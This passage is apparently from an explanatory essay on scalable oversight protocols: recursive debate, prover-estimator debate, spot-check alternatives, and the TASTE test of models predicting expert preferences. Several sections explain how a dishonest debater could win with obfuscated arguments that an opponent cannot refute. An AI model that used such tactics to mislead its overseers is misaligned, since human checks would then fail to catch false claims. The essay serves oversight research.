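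The constants are also very large. With K = 1, the published protocol has people judge the disputed step about 20 million times, though a practical version could probably use far fewer judgements.

These bounds apply to one debate, and training would take many debates. The theorems show that an honest strategy can win, but not that training will find it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that the models learn by playing against each other and can predict human judgement very accurately on any question. A must also be able to write out its reasoning in a form that a person could check with enough time. After training, nobody gives feedback, and users trust A's answer unless B points out a flaw. The paper leaves open what happens if human judges are consistently wrong about some questions.

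### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Writing out every step is impractical for a large piece of software, so in a recursive debate A splits its claim into subclaims, B disputes one, A splits that one further, and so on. But this allows A to win with an obfuscated argument, in which both models can detect that there is a mistake but neither can locate it.

For example, a computer can quickly test whether a large number is prime, but no known method lets an ordinary computer quickly find the factors of one that isn't. Suppose A falsely claims that such a number is prime. A divides the smaller numbers into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. B knows that this is false but has to guess which range to dispute. If only one range contains a factor each time, B has a 1 in 100,000 chance of guessing correctly five times in a row.

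*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that B doesn't have to find the mistake. The prover splits its claim into subclaims, and the estimator says how likely each combination of them is to be true. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that subclaim, and a human judgement settles the last round. In each round, the prover earns reward in proportion to the estimator's error, but only if it named the right direction.

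In the prime number example, the estimator can assign each range a 90% chance of containing no factor, but also assign certainty to exactly one range containing one, which makes the prover's overall claim false. The prover can't identify that range, so it will probably pick one without a factor, where the estimate is only ten percentage points too low. If the same thing happens in the next round, the error is about one point, so the prover earns almost nothing from its false claim.

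The same trick could defeat a true claim. If all ten subclaims are true, the estimator can still rule out that all ten are true, with each of its estimates again only ten points off. The protocol therefore works only for stable arguments. An argument is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the probability of each subclaim change the probability of the conclusion by at most ρε.

A claim that needs two true subclaims has a ρ of 2, so errors double with each level in the simple model. If the claim is instead that most studies support a drug, and two-thirds of them do, ρ is 4, because a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. The first version of the paper had an error in its main theorem because of how it defined stability, which a July 2026 revision corrected.

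Under the corrected theorem, an honest prover can win against any estimator if it knows the answers to its subclaims and has a stable argument. An estimator can also win on average against a dishonest prover, with not much more computation than the prover uses, even if nobody can check the subclaims. The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are true.

With q subclaims per claim and d levels, the older kind of recursive debate may take about q^d debates before B finds a single flaw. Prover-estimator debate takes about ρ^d to give a useful training signal. If each claim rests on 12 studies, eight of which support it, and there are five levels, prover-estimator debate takes roughly 1,000 debates instead of 250,000. Each debate ends with a human judgement, so this greatly reduces the number of labels needed. But if each claim has two subclaims and needs both to be true, q and ρ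 are both 2, and the number of labels doesn't fall.

The estimator also needs a lot of computation. The bound on this computation includes a factor of 2^(3q), which is about 69 billion for q = 12 subclaims.

The guarantee about training applies only if the models reach an equilibrium in which the prover's strategy is the best available when the estimator responds as well as it can. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the prover then answers nearly all questions correctly, if it can judge its subclaims correctly and its arguments are stable. They don't prove that training real language models reaches this equilibrium. Consistent human mistakes are also a problem for this protocol.

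Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, doubt that developers can count on having two equally capable models, one of which is truthful. Their protocols instead use one model and spot checks. If a conclusion would stay the same with 1% of the human answers wrong, a person has to check on the order of 100 answers, no matter how many the task involves. This version protects only against a model with limited computing power.

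If the conclusion depends on every answer, the person may have to check them all. But Chen and colleagues argue that a conclusion this fragile means little, because people make mistakes. They suggest asking several people, or rephrasing the question, and taking the majority answer. Like voting on subanswers, this helps only if people don't all make the same mistake.

### Can models stand in for experts?

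Labels would be much less scarce if models could judge as experts do, and doubly-efficient debate already assumes that the debaters can predict human judgement. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can predict expert judgement of proposals for AI safety research, which have no checkable answer. A model read two proposals and predicted which one an experienced researcher preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers.

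The test has only 92 pairs, so each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. Most models did no better than chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

If a judgement from Fable 5 has a 60% chance of being right and one from a researcher has a 77% chance, the model's judgement carries at most 0.03 bits of information and the researcher's at most 0.22. Seven or eight independent judgements from the model would be needed to match one from a researcher, and a model's judgements are unlikely to be independent. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points.

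Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although their instructions said not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Given its overall score, it must have been right on only about a quarter of the other 18. Taking the majority of several answers from a model with this bias would make the result worse.

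The test may underrate both the researchers and the models. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculated that researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and pointed out that the models wrote little and couldn't search the web. A model that disagreed with the experts may also sometimes have picked the better proposal.

Collecting the expert labels took about 90 hours of researchers' time. Four researchers scored each proposal, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, their preferences matched those of researchers outside their pair only 53% of the time. After discussion, agreement reached 68% for judgements in which the researcher felt strongly confident. It reached 77% on the final pairs of proposals, whose scores also had to differ by at least two points on a five-point scale.

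A benchmark can leave out the pairs on which experts are unsure, but an overseer who has split up a task needs an answer to every subquestion. When researchers were less confident, or hadn't yet discussed the proposals, agreement was between 42% and 59%, close to chance.
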